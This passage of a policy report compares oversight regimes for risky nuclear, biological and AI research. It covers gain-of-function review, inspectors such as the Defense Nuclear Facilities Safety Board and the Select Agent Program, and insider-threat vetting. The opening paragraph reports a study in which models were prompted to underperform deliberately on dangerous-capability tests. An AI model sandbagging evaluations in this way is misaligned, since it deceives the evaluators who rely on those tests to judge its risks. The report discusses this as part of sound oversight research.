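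Tests also give only a lower limit on what a model can do. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, the testers may have asked badly or given it the wrong tools. A model can also be prompted to score below its ability. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues got two leading models of the time to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary questions. The experiment did not show that models do this unprompted.

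One way to handle this uncertainty comes from the nuclear rules, which put a building with enough plutonium for a chain reaction in the higher category unless the contractor can rule one out. Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. This approach rightly places the burden of proof on the company, but it depends on the company's willingness to admit doubt about a product it wants to sell.

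The sum of ratios is harder to transfer to AI because it relies on doses from different isotopes adding up, and nobody has a common unit for skill in biology, skill in hacking and the ability to work unsupervised. A model that falls just short of a company's threshold in each of these might be more dangerous than one that crosses a single threshold.

An outside body could still control the order of events. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries including nuclear power and chemicals. Under their strictest option for AI, a developer would register and assess its model, which would go into a tier according to its risk. The developer would then submit a security plan for a government institute to approve and inspect. The institute could fine developers or suspend their operations.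 Mitch and colleagues expect this option to provide the most security and burden companies the most. It would need a new law, and because it mainly covers theft and tampering, it would not settle how to measure a model's abilities.

The procedure for unreviewed safety questions may be easier to apply to AI than the hazard categories. Under it, a developer would need approval before giving an already approved model new tools, more training or access to more sensitive systems, if the change could create a danger that the original tests had not covered. At nuclear sites, the contractor decides which changes to send for approval. An AI company that updates its models every few weeks would make that decision far more often, and usually with a release date approaching.

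## Reviewing individual experiments in the life sciences

In the United States, a chain of reviewers decides whether a risky life sciences experiment should go ahead, starting with the scientist who proposes it. Most of the later reviewers have a say only because the federal government funds the research.

### One proposal and its reviewers

Suppose a microbiologist at a university wants to expose tuberculosis bacteria to a new drug to find out which mutations let them survive. Doctors would like to know this before prescribing the drug. But the experiment could produce a strain that the drug cannot kill. Resistance to treatment is one of seven outcomes that can make research "dangerous gain-of-function" work under the US Government's July 2026 policy.

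The microbiologist reviews her own project first. Before applying for federal money, she must state in writing whether it meets, or might meet, the definition. In addition to the test of the seven outcomes, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If she thinks her project might qualify, she writes a first analysis of its risks and benefits with a university committee called an institutional review entity. This committee needs at least five members who know the field and have no conflict of interest over the project. A separate university official certifies that the application is truthful.

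The funding agency can reject the proposal at this point. If it is still interested, it asks for a fuller assessment and passes that assessment to a single federal review body, whose members are to include specialists in biology, law enforcement and national security. That body should reply within 90 days, or within 30 if the work is urgent. The applicant's "risk mitigation plan" has to change the experiment so that it no longer counts as dangerous gain-of-function research; better containment alone is not enough. The review body then makes a recommendation, and the agency decides.

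The microbiologist could also answer "no" at the start. The review body may check up to a quarter of such answers at random each year, and if hers is deliberately false, she and her university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. If her bacteria later turn out to meet the definition, she must stop work and report it within 24 hours.

The university's biosafety committee separately decides whether to approve experiments that involve genetic engineering, under the Guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. It reviews the containment, the facilities and the staff's training. The committee has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the university. Growing natural tuberculosis bacteria with a drug involves no genetic engineering, so the Guidelines do not cover it, although many committees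 review such work anyway. If the microbiologist then engineered one of the mutations into a fresh strain, she would need the committee's approval.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can stop | Role in privately funded work |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist | Her own experiment | Must assess it if her institution takes federal life-science money |
| Institutional review entity | Nothing directly, though the university can decline to submit the proposal | The institution must identify risky projects, but need not send them for federal review |
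| Biosafety committee | Any experiment the NIH Guidelines cover | The same, if the institution takes NIH money for genetic engineering research |
| Funding agency | Federal funding | Receives a yearly report on risky projects at institutions it funds |
| Federal review body | Nothing directly, because it advises the agency | None |

A company that takes no federal research money can avoid every reviewer in the table except its own scientists. The main exception is the law on select agents, which applies regardless of who funds the work. It requires federal approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed germ resistant to a drug that doctors rely on, but the list does not include tuberculosis.

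### Fifty years of repairs

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be harmful. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under containment matched to its risk. NIH turned their conclusions into its Guidelines in 1976.

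The Guidelines covered accidents but not the risk that a result might help someone make a weapon. The government had no policy on that risk until 2012, after the two H5N1 teams had made bird flu spread between mammals. It then told its agencies to search their grants for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed germs and toxins, and in 2014 it required universities to do the same. A list is easy to apply but can omit dangerous agents. This one did not include the SARS coronavirus, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

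In October 2014, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House halted new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), issued a framework for such work. The framework based review on what an experiment would produce rather than on a list of viruses. Before NIH could fund a proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, an HHS panel had to review it. The framework did not cover pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, according to the *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. It also did not cover other departments' grants.

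Congress then ordered the White House science office to set a single policy for all federal agencies by 29 December 2023 and to review it at least every four years, according to PolicyRisk's *Federally-funded Research with Enhanced Pathogens of Pandemic Potential*. The policy appeared in May 2024. It merged the earlier rules into one system with two categories, dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, and banned federal funding for either in seven countries, including China and Russia. *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explained to university administrators how NIH would apply the policy.

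The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. That week, NIH's *Implementation Update* told grant holders that NIH had withdrawn its instructions and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, NIH gave them less than two weeks to search their projects for work that met the new definition.

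The replacement was due that September but did not appear until July 2026. In the meantime NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The July 2026 policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the federal review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed no detailed guidance from NIH and described the flagged work as paused. So in December 2026 the funding ban is in force, but the microbiologist in the example apparently has no way to get approval.

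The NIH Guidelines also remain in force, but NIH wants to replace them. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published in August, its draft policy would cover natural pathogens as well as engineered ones. It would also let a single committee member approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the Guidelines forbid. Institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, whereas the public now usually has to request them under freedom of information law. Public comment closed in October, and NIH has not announced a decision.

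### Three projects in five years

The department's panel had reviewed only three projects by January 2023, all from NIH, and its recommendations did not bind the funding agency, The Hill reported in *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. NIH referred two of the projects in 2018, both from the laboratories that had done the H5N1 work. The panel found them acceptable if the researchers made changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and it concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*. NIH released the money in 2019.

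Three projects in five years could mean that such experiments are rare or that agencies seldom referred them. GAO's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) could not rule out the second possibility. The auditors found that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. They asked HHS to define the phrase and to tell the public more about who sat on the panel and how it worked. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with two of the three recommendations and accepted the third.

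A grant to the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance shows how much depends on what a reviewer expects. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology used some of the money to put spike proteins from newly discovered bat coronaviruses onto another bat virus. NIH had decided that the 2017 framework did not apply because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that this was unexpected, and that the viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. Critics thought a reviewer should have foreseen the possibility. The words "reasonably anticipated" fit both positions, which is the problem GAO described.

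The US Government's new policy tries to fix this. An outcome counts if scientists in the field would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. This is clearer, but the policy does not put a number on the likelihood, and reviewers must still judge what counts as a significant consequence for society. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, thought the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to an article republished by 虎嗅网.

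Evidence about the local biosafety committees is less complete. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, the campaign group that later exposed the infections at Texas A&M, asked committees across the country for their minutes, and many refused or had none. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported in 2025 that some institutions were still stonewalling requests for committee records. Since June 2025 NIH has published committee membership lists and has expected institutions to post the committees' minutes online.

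HHS has been less open about its own reviews. GAO found in January 2026 that the department told other federal bodies how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens, and how it was managing the risks, but did not report this more widely. None of this measures how often a committee approves an experiment that it should have refused, though researchers could start to study that using the minutes that are now public.

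### Who should decide

Members of a university committee usually work for the same university as the applicant. The university takes a share of every grant to cover its overheads, and a member who blocks a colleague's project may need that colleague's vote on her own project next year. The ban on conflicts of interest covers a member's stake in the project under review, but it can hardly remove the university's general interest in winning grants.

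Supporters of local review reply that local reviewers can visit the lab and already know the building, the equipment and the applicant's habits, which a national panel would have to learn from paperwork. Few people understand a narrow field well enough to judge an experiment in it, and most of them work in universities.

Delay also does harm. The pause has held up some antibody studies and research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. According to the article on 虎嗅网, critics feared that the pause would hold back work that was not high-risk, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research.

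The objection that review delays research was weak against the 2017 framework, because a national panel that reviews three projects in five years delays very little science. The objection is stronger now because the new definition can apply to any pathogen, and the first search under the executive order led NIH to pause 40 projects. A narrower definition would let the federal body concentrate on experiments that could start a pandemic and leave the tuberculosis work to local committees.

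The largest gap in oversight is privately funded research. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that the government's biosecurity advisers found in 2023 that privately funded research with pandemic risks went largely unseen. The July 2026 policy covers some of this research through the yearly reports, which agencies will treat as confidential business information where appropriate. A working group is to explore rules for the rest.

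The rules on synthetic DNA, which a laboratory can order by post and use to build a virus, have the same gap. From July 2027, federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow a national policy on screening orders, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that other customers need not. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that legislation to close the gap has already been drafted.

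### A board with the power to refuse

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has repeatedly introduced legislation to create an independent agency that would review risky projects before any federal department funds them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. His Risky Research Review Act would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, with scientists and national security specialists from outside government. Federal departments could not fund high-risk research that the board rejected.

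The federal review body in the July 2026 policy resembles this board but is weaker, because the agencies that fund the research set it up and it only makes recommendations to them. A board that gives no grants would have no research programme of its own to protect. A law would also last longer than a White House policy, as the fate of the 2024 rules shows.

However, the board might refuse too much research, because the public would blame it for an outbreak but would probably never hear about a vaccine that its refusals had prevented. The board would also control only federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could proceed without its approval. Congress had not passed the bill when the White House issued its policy.

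### Dangerous experiments on AI models

In the United States, nobody outside an AI company has to approve an experiment that makes a model more dangerous. In August 2025 OpenAI trained a copy of its model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The company was about to publish the model's weights and wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. The reasoning behind the H5N1 work was similar. OpenAI consulted outside experts on its method, but they had no power to stop the experiment.

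The experiment was worth doing, since the alternative was to publish the weights without knowing the result. But a microbiologist with an equally good reason would have needed other people's agreement first. The companies' own frameworks mostly govern what happens after a test has shown that a model is dangerous, and contain much less about experiments intended to make a model dangerous.

The federal biology policy applies once someone proposes to use federal money to turn a computer's design into an organism. That boundary is becoming harder to enforce. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that propose experiments and robotic laboratories that scientists can run remotely, and warns that existing policy does not address the dual-use risks of combining them. Private companies are building many of these laboratories,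 and one of the companies, Lila Sciences, has raised about half a billion dollars. If such a company takes no federal money and avoids select agents, it can turn a design into a living organism without outside review.

Some of the biology rules would be easy to copy. Before a large training run or a deliberate attempt to make a model dangerous, an AI company could require its researchers to state in writing what harmful abilities might result, and could give the statement to a committee that included people from outside the company. Random checks of the statements that predict no harmful abilities would matter most, because the people who want to start the run also decide whether it needs review. The company would have to do this voluntarily, because it has no federal grant that could be withdrawn.

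### Controlling the data

Regulators could also control a model's training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tests involving human viruses. After another team trained it further on sequences from viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting such sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit this kind of work, because the work is done entirely on computers.

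*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which some of the same researchers helped to write, proposes five levels of control for data about pathogens. The levels' names imitate those of biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in principle at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference.

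| Biosecurity data level | What a model could learn from the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern | Most biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Their genome sequences |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or avoid detection | Tests of how well a virus binds to tissue from different animals |
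| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Laboratory measurements of those properties |
| BDL-4 | How to make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Data on variants shown to spread more easily |

BDL-0 data would stay open to everyone. At the highest levels, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer that held the data, and only checked results could leave. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay there too, because its weights could retain much of the information in the data. Health researchers in England already work on patient records in a similar way, though not to train large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists could share data quickly.

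The proposal partly answers the objection that a general-purpose model offers no single experiment to flag, because somebody has to decide to create a new dataset on what makes a virus spread, and that decision can be reviewed. But the levels rest on the assumption that a model learns more about danger from laboratory measurements than from genome sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision, but sequences of most known human viruses are already public. The controls would also do little about a general language model that learned its biology from published papers.

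## Outside inspectors and regulators

A review committee judges an experiment before it begins, mostly from documents. Inspectors check whether the laboratory then follows the rules, and their independence and power depend on whom they work for. In American nuclear and biological research, they may work for the agency that wants the results, an outside board that can only advise, or a regulator that can close the laboratory.

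### The Energy Department as its own regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear weapons programme in 1947. From 1954 it also promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because promoting the industry conflicted with regulating it. Three Democratic members of Congress recalled this history in 2025 when they accused the Energy Department of straying into civilian regulation, according to the American Nuclear Society's news report *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025).

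The 1974 law gave civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The weapons sites went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, so the conflict remained there. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, by a department official (Sosson, 2026), quotes the law's description of the Energy Secretary as the "operator and regulator" of these sites.

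The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects the contractors and can fine them. It is separate from the offices that run the weapons programmes, but it answers to the Secretary. This has some advantages: the inspectors have security clearances and know the buildings, and the Secretary alone is accountable to Congress for both production and safety. But the Secretary also has to choose between production and safety when they conflict, and outsiders may never learn about the choice.

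The Energy Department owned Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for warheads. It also bought everything the plant made and supervised its safety. This arrangement failed badly, and other agencies brought the case against the plant's contractor, Rockwell. Agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant in June 1989, and Rockwell later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

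In 1995 an advisory committee advised the U.S. Department of Energy to hand over its nuclear safety regulation to an outside body. The department tested this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at three sites. The NRC thought it could regulate them at a modest cost, but the department disagreed and dropped the idea in 1999.

### A board that can only advise

Congress had already created a weaker outside check in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). According to the board, the law provides for five nuclear safety experts, no more than three from one political party. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent. The board has its own technical staff, including resident inspectors at the larger sites, but the Department of Energy does not have to follow its advice.

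The board's main power is to make the department answer in public. It first sends the Energy Secretary a draft recommendation for comment, then publishes the final version. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. If he accepts, he has another 90 days to produce a plan for carrying it out. If he rejects it, the board can reaffirm its recommendation, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and report it to Congress. Refusing is uncomfortable because the record will show who ignored the warning if an accident follows.

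The department has sometimes rejected the board's recommendations despite that discomfort. In 2019 the board recommended better protection for workers near the Savannah River buildings that handle tritium, where a fire or explosion could expose many people. The department rejected the recommendation, saying its existing plans dealt with the danger.

The board also needs the department's cooperation to get information. In 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, Defense Daily reported. Congress then narrowed the Secretary's power to refuse access, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico group critical of nuclear weapons work. In 2022 the board and the department signed an agreement that seemed to settle the dispute, but Exchange Monitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access* reported four years later that it had resumed.

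The board listed no refusals in its July 2025 report to Congress, and in its January 2026 report it complained of delays but not of formal refusals. On 10 March 2026 senior department officials sent field staff a memorandum on dealing with the board. In April Lee (2026), by then the board's only member, asked the Energy Secretary for either a plan to meet the requests of the board's staff or a formal decision to refuse them. The department had supplied one of the five items the board had complained about in January.

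By July the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, including some for information that the board's staff had long received, according to Exchange Monitor (2026). DNFSB (2026) linked some of the refusals to the March memorandum. The board could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at Pantex, and it had not seen many of the safety rules that the department was rewriting. In an article about the Nevada test site, Neugeboren (2026) adds that the department withheld schedules of highly hazardous work, which inspectors need in order to arrange to watch it.

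The board was losing members at the same time. It needs three for a quorum, which it lost in October 2023 and regained when Patricia Lee joined in 2024. Joyce Connery retired in early 2025, leaving two members. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, finished his term on 18 October 2025, leaving only Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Lee was still the only member in August 2026, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the anti-nuclear website nuclear-news. The post blamed administrations of both parties for leaving the seats empty.

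After a year without a quorum, the board can offer "only nonbinding advice", as The Spokesman-Review reported from a GAO audit. Its recommendations were never binding, but it can no longer issue formal recommendations that require a public answer. Before he left, Summers gave senior staff the authority to demand reports from the department, and the staff have kept working. The board can still write letters, such as one from April 2026 in which Lee "advises" the department to keep enough federal safety staff on duty in any future government shutdown, since contractors may carry on with dangerous work.

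The department, the board's own members and Congress have all contributed to the board's troubles. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that poor relationships among earlier members had made the agency less effective, although it had since fixed most of the problems. In its defence authorisation law for 2020, Congress barred members in most cases from staying on after their terms expired, so a President can now empty the board by nominating nobody.

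### The power to close a reactor

A civilian reactor in the US cannot operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can change, suspend or revoke that licence. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at the plants. It also requires operators to report certain events and performance figures, and sends more inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems, as Mitch and colleagues describe. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed closed for about two years.

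A regulator with this power may still fail to use it in time. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC instead let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the reactor's coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to save the owner money. Although the NRC had no reactors of its own to protect, it was reluctant to impose large costs before it had proof of danger.

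The NRC also depends on the President for its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its five commissioners, although presidents had traditionally let commissioners serve out their terms.

### From registration to suspension

The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the CDC and the Agriculture Department, has similar powers over laboratories that hold select agents. A company that wants to study the plague bacterium, for example, must first tell the programme which germs it wants to hold, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what purpose. Inspectors visit to check the application before the programme issues a certificate. This can take years. One of the seven applications approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

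The certificate covers only the work described in it, so the company needs approval to add a germ, a room or a line of research. It must normally renew the certificate every three years, after a full inspection. Inspectors can also come unannounced. They examine the laboratory and its records, then send the company a report. The company must reply with proof that it has fixed any problems. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 working days, according to its annual summary.

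If inspectors find several serious or repeated breaches, the company has 30 days to fix them, or it can agree to a longer corrective plan and report on its progress. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* also describes orders for more urgent dangers, which can suspend work on one germ, by one scientist or in one area while the rest of the laboratory stays open. The programme can also suspend or revoke the whole registration, refer the company for possible fines, or notify the FBI of a suspected crime.

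The latest annual figures, for 2024, cover 230 registered institutions and 196 inspections. The programme suspended nobody and revoked no registrations. It received nine reports of losses and none of theft. Eight of the reported losses resulted from poor record-keeping, such as failing to note that staff had used up or destroyed a sample. In the ninth case, the laboratory recovered the material.

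There were also 273 reports of releases, but a "release" can be a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and need not involve an escape from the building. Registered institutions reported only 83. The other 190 came from unregistered institutions, such as hospital laboratories, which may discover what is in a patient's sample only after staff have handled it. Releases at unregistered institutions accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment, and nobody fell ill.

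According to the programme, no laboratory worker has died from regulated work with these agents since the programme began in 2003. That is a good record, but it relies on laboratories to report honestly, which Texas A&M did not do in 2006, and it counts only work that the rules cover. In 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died of plague after working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted.

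### Fort Detrick, 2019

In July 2019 the programme suspended the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The laboratory, which had about 900 staff, studies Ebola, plague and other diseases that might be used as weapons.

For years the institute had used a steam plant to sterilise waste water from its high-containment laboratories. Storms flooded and ruined the plant in May 2018, and the institute switched to a chemical system. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found leaks and mechanical faults in the new system. They also found that staff were not following safety procedures and that some had not had the refresher training they needed. One person had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without the required breathing protection while colleagues worked on a monkey. Another had propped open a door while removing hazardous waste.

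The CDC ordered the institute to stop its work with select agents. Neither the Army nor the CDC knew of any escaped germs or infected people. The institute resumed some experiments that November, after retraining staff and improving the waste system, and regained its full registration in March 2020.

The Army could not overrule the suspension, even though it interrupted research that the Army considered important to national defence. The Energy Department, by contrast, could have declined a recommendation from the Safety Board to stop work at Los Alamos. The CDC was much less open with the public than the Safety Board. It declined to give details, citing national security, and residents learned of the suspension from their local newspaper in August.

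The programme is not fully separate from the laboratories it inspects, because both agencies that run it have their own high-containment laboratories. The Agriculture Department leads inspections of the CDC's laboratories to reduce this conflict of interest, but in 2017 GAO found that the programme lacked full structural independence and had not properly assessed the resulting risks.

### Pirbright, 2007

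A leaking drain also caused the best-known British failure. On 3 August 2007 officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the laboratories at Pirbright. The virus was a strain from Britain's 1967 epidemic that no longer circulated in animals, but laboratories at Pirbright were using it that July.

The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, owned the site and worked with small amounts of the virus. Merial, a private company that leased part of the site, grew thousands of litres of it to make vaccine. Merial treated its waste water with acid, which did not reliably kill all the virus. The water then ran through old pipes to the institute's treatment plant, where caustic soda was supposed to kill any virus that remained.

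The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found unsealed manholes and cracked pipes with tree roots growing through them. It concluded that live virus had probably leaked into the soil, perhaps helped by that July's heavy rain. Builders' lorries had then probably carried contaminated mud off the site and along a road near the first farm. The investigators could not prove every step, partly because the site kept poor records of the vehicles.

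People at Pirbright had known for years that the pipes needed work. The institute, Merial and the environment department, Defra, had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money. Each operator could regard the other as partly responsible, because Merial sent far more virus into the drains, while the institute owned the site and ran the final treatment.

Defra licensed and inspected both operators. It was also one of the institute's main customers, paying for research and the testing of suspected outbreaks. It could have forbidden Merial to discharge live virus until the drains were repaired, but this would have interrupted vaccine production and put pressure on Defra to help pay for the repairs. There is no proof that this is why Defra held back. Its inspectors may simply have relied too heavily on the final treatment and given too little thought to the pipes leading to it.

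The disease reached eight farms by the end of September. The outbreak cost the government about £47 million and farmers more than £100 million. After an official review led by Sir Bill Callaghan, the HSE took over the inspections from Defra. American regulators have also paid more attention to waste water, and in January 2024 they proposed new select-agent requirements for systems that decontaminate liquid waste (Federal Register, 2024).

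### What makes an inspection work

Defra had enough legal power at Pirbright but was too close to one of the laboratories it regulated. The Safety Board is independent of the weapons programmes but cannot stop them.

| Inspector | Access | Can it stop work? | Ties to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, at its own sites | Full | Yes | Owns the sites and wants the weapons |
| Safety Board | Guaranteed by law, but restricted in 2026 | No | None |
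| NRC | Resident inspectors at the plants | Yes | None, though it has been reluctant to impose costs |
| Select Agent Program | Announced and surprise visits | Yes | Its parent agencies run some laboratories |
| Defra, at Pirbright in 2007 | Licensing inspections | Yes | A main customer of the institute |

In a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes and concluded that effective oversight needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it.

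The evidence is strongest on verification. The Defense Department at first let its contractors certify their own computer security. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that some lacked basic protections such as a second login step. The department later began to require outside assessments for many contracts. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing hospitals and insurers that had assessed themselves.

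A regulator that relies on yearly budgets, new appointments or renewed legislation can easily lose its power without anyone voting to abolish it. The health regulator's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while reported breaches rose. The law behind the security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce them. Empty seats on the Safety Board weakened its recommendations in much the same way.

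Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators seldom punish anyone and usually prefer to agree on a plan to fix the problem. The Select Agent Program's figures for 2024, which show no suspensions, fit this pattern. This could mean that the laboratories are careful or that the inspectors are lenient, and we cannot tell which from the figures alone. The earlier suspension at Fort Detrick did at least show laboratories that regulators are able and willing to use this power.

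Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produced the best security, because too little information about breaches and compliance is public. Their cases also mostly concern theft and sabotage, whereas Pirbright and Fort Detrick were failures of safety. Their four elements do not include separation from the sponsor. A customer can sometimes be a strict inspector, as when the Defense Department protects its own secrets. Defra had good reason to be strict, since it bore much of the cost of an outbreak, but the drains still went unrepaired.

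Like Defra, the US government could become both the regulator and a large customer of the organizations it oversees, in this case AI companies. Responsibility for security could also be divided, as it was at Pirbright, because many developers run their models on computers that belong to someone else. An AI inspector would therefore need access to the systems of both the developer and the computers' owner. The permanent examiners that some proposals would place inside AI companies would need the same access. They would also need a legal right to information, which METR did not have when it worked at Anthropic's invitation.

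An order to stop work would be harder to define for an AI developer than for Fort Detrick, where the germs could stay locked in freezers while the experiments stopped. An order that halted only the training of new models would leave a developer free to keep using a dangerous model it had already built.

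## Vetting staff and guarding material, data and model weights

A laboratory has to vet its staff as well as guard what they handle, because staff are there all year and know where everything is. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), an insider committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material that investigators have been able to explain. Bunn and Sagan think the unexplained thefts were inside jobs too, because the material disappeared without anyone noticing.

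### Clearances and yearly checks

Staff who work with American nuclear weapons need a Q clearance, the Energy Department's authorisation for access to its most secret information. Investigators look into applicants' finances, foreign contacts and criminal records, and interview people who know them. Cleared employees may still see a secret only if their job requires it, a rule known as "need-to-know". The rule limits what one spy can take, but it can also slow the work. At wartime Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on regular meetings where scientists discussed the whole bomb, although Groves preferred to keep each group to its own task.

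Because people change after they get a clearance, the staff who could do the most harm must also belong to the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program. The department created the program by merging two older schemes, according to its *Human Reliability Program* (2004). The program covers people who assemble or guard nuclear weapons, and anyone with access to large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

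The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* describes the checks on members. Each year, a supervisor reviews their work, a doctor examines them and a psychologist interviews them. A manager then weighs the results, and a security specialist checks their file. Members also take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year. After five days off sick, they need a written recommendation from the programme's medical staff before they return. They must report any colleague whose behaviour worries them, and the listed signs include unpaid debts and moodiness. Under eCFR's *General requirements for HRP certification*, any doubt about a person counts against them.

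A supervisor who has credible evidence that someone is unreliable must take them off sensitive work at once. Removal alone does not cut their pay, and anyone who loses certification can ask for a hearing. These protections make the programme more effective as well as fairer, because people are more willing to report a friend if the report will not ruin the friend's life.

Even so, reporting often fails. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 per cent of whom had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The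 study did not count the harmless employees who had also worried someone, so the figure is less useful than it sounds.

The two-person rule guards against threats that vetting misses. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that anyone handling a nuclear weapon must have a second qualified person present, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. Suppose one employee in a thousand is a hostile insider. If managers pair people at random and insiders act alone, both members of a pair will be hostile only once in a million pairings. But if a hostile insider has a one-in-ten chance of working beside an accomplice, this will happen once in ten thousand pairings.

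Conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan consulted. Both members of a pair may also be loyal but give way under threat. In 2004 robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by holding hostage the families of the two managers who had to open the vault together.

### The anthrax letters

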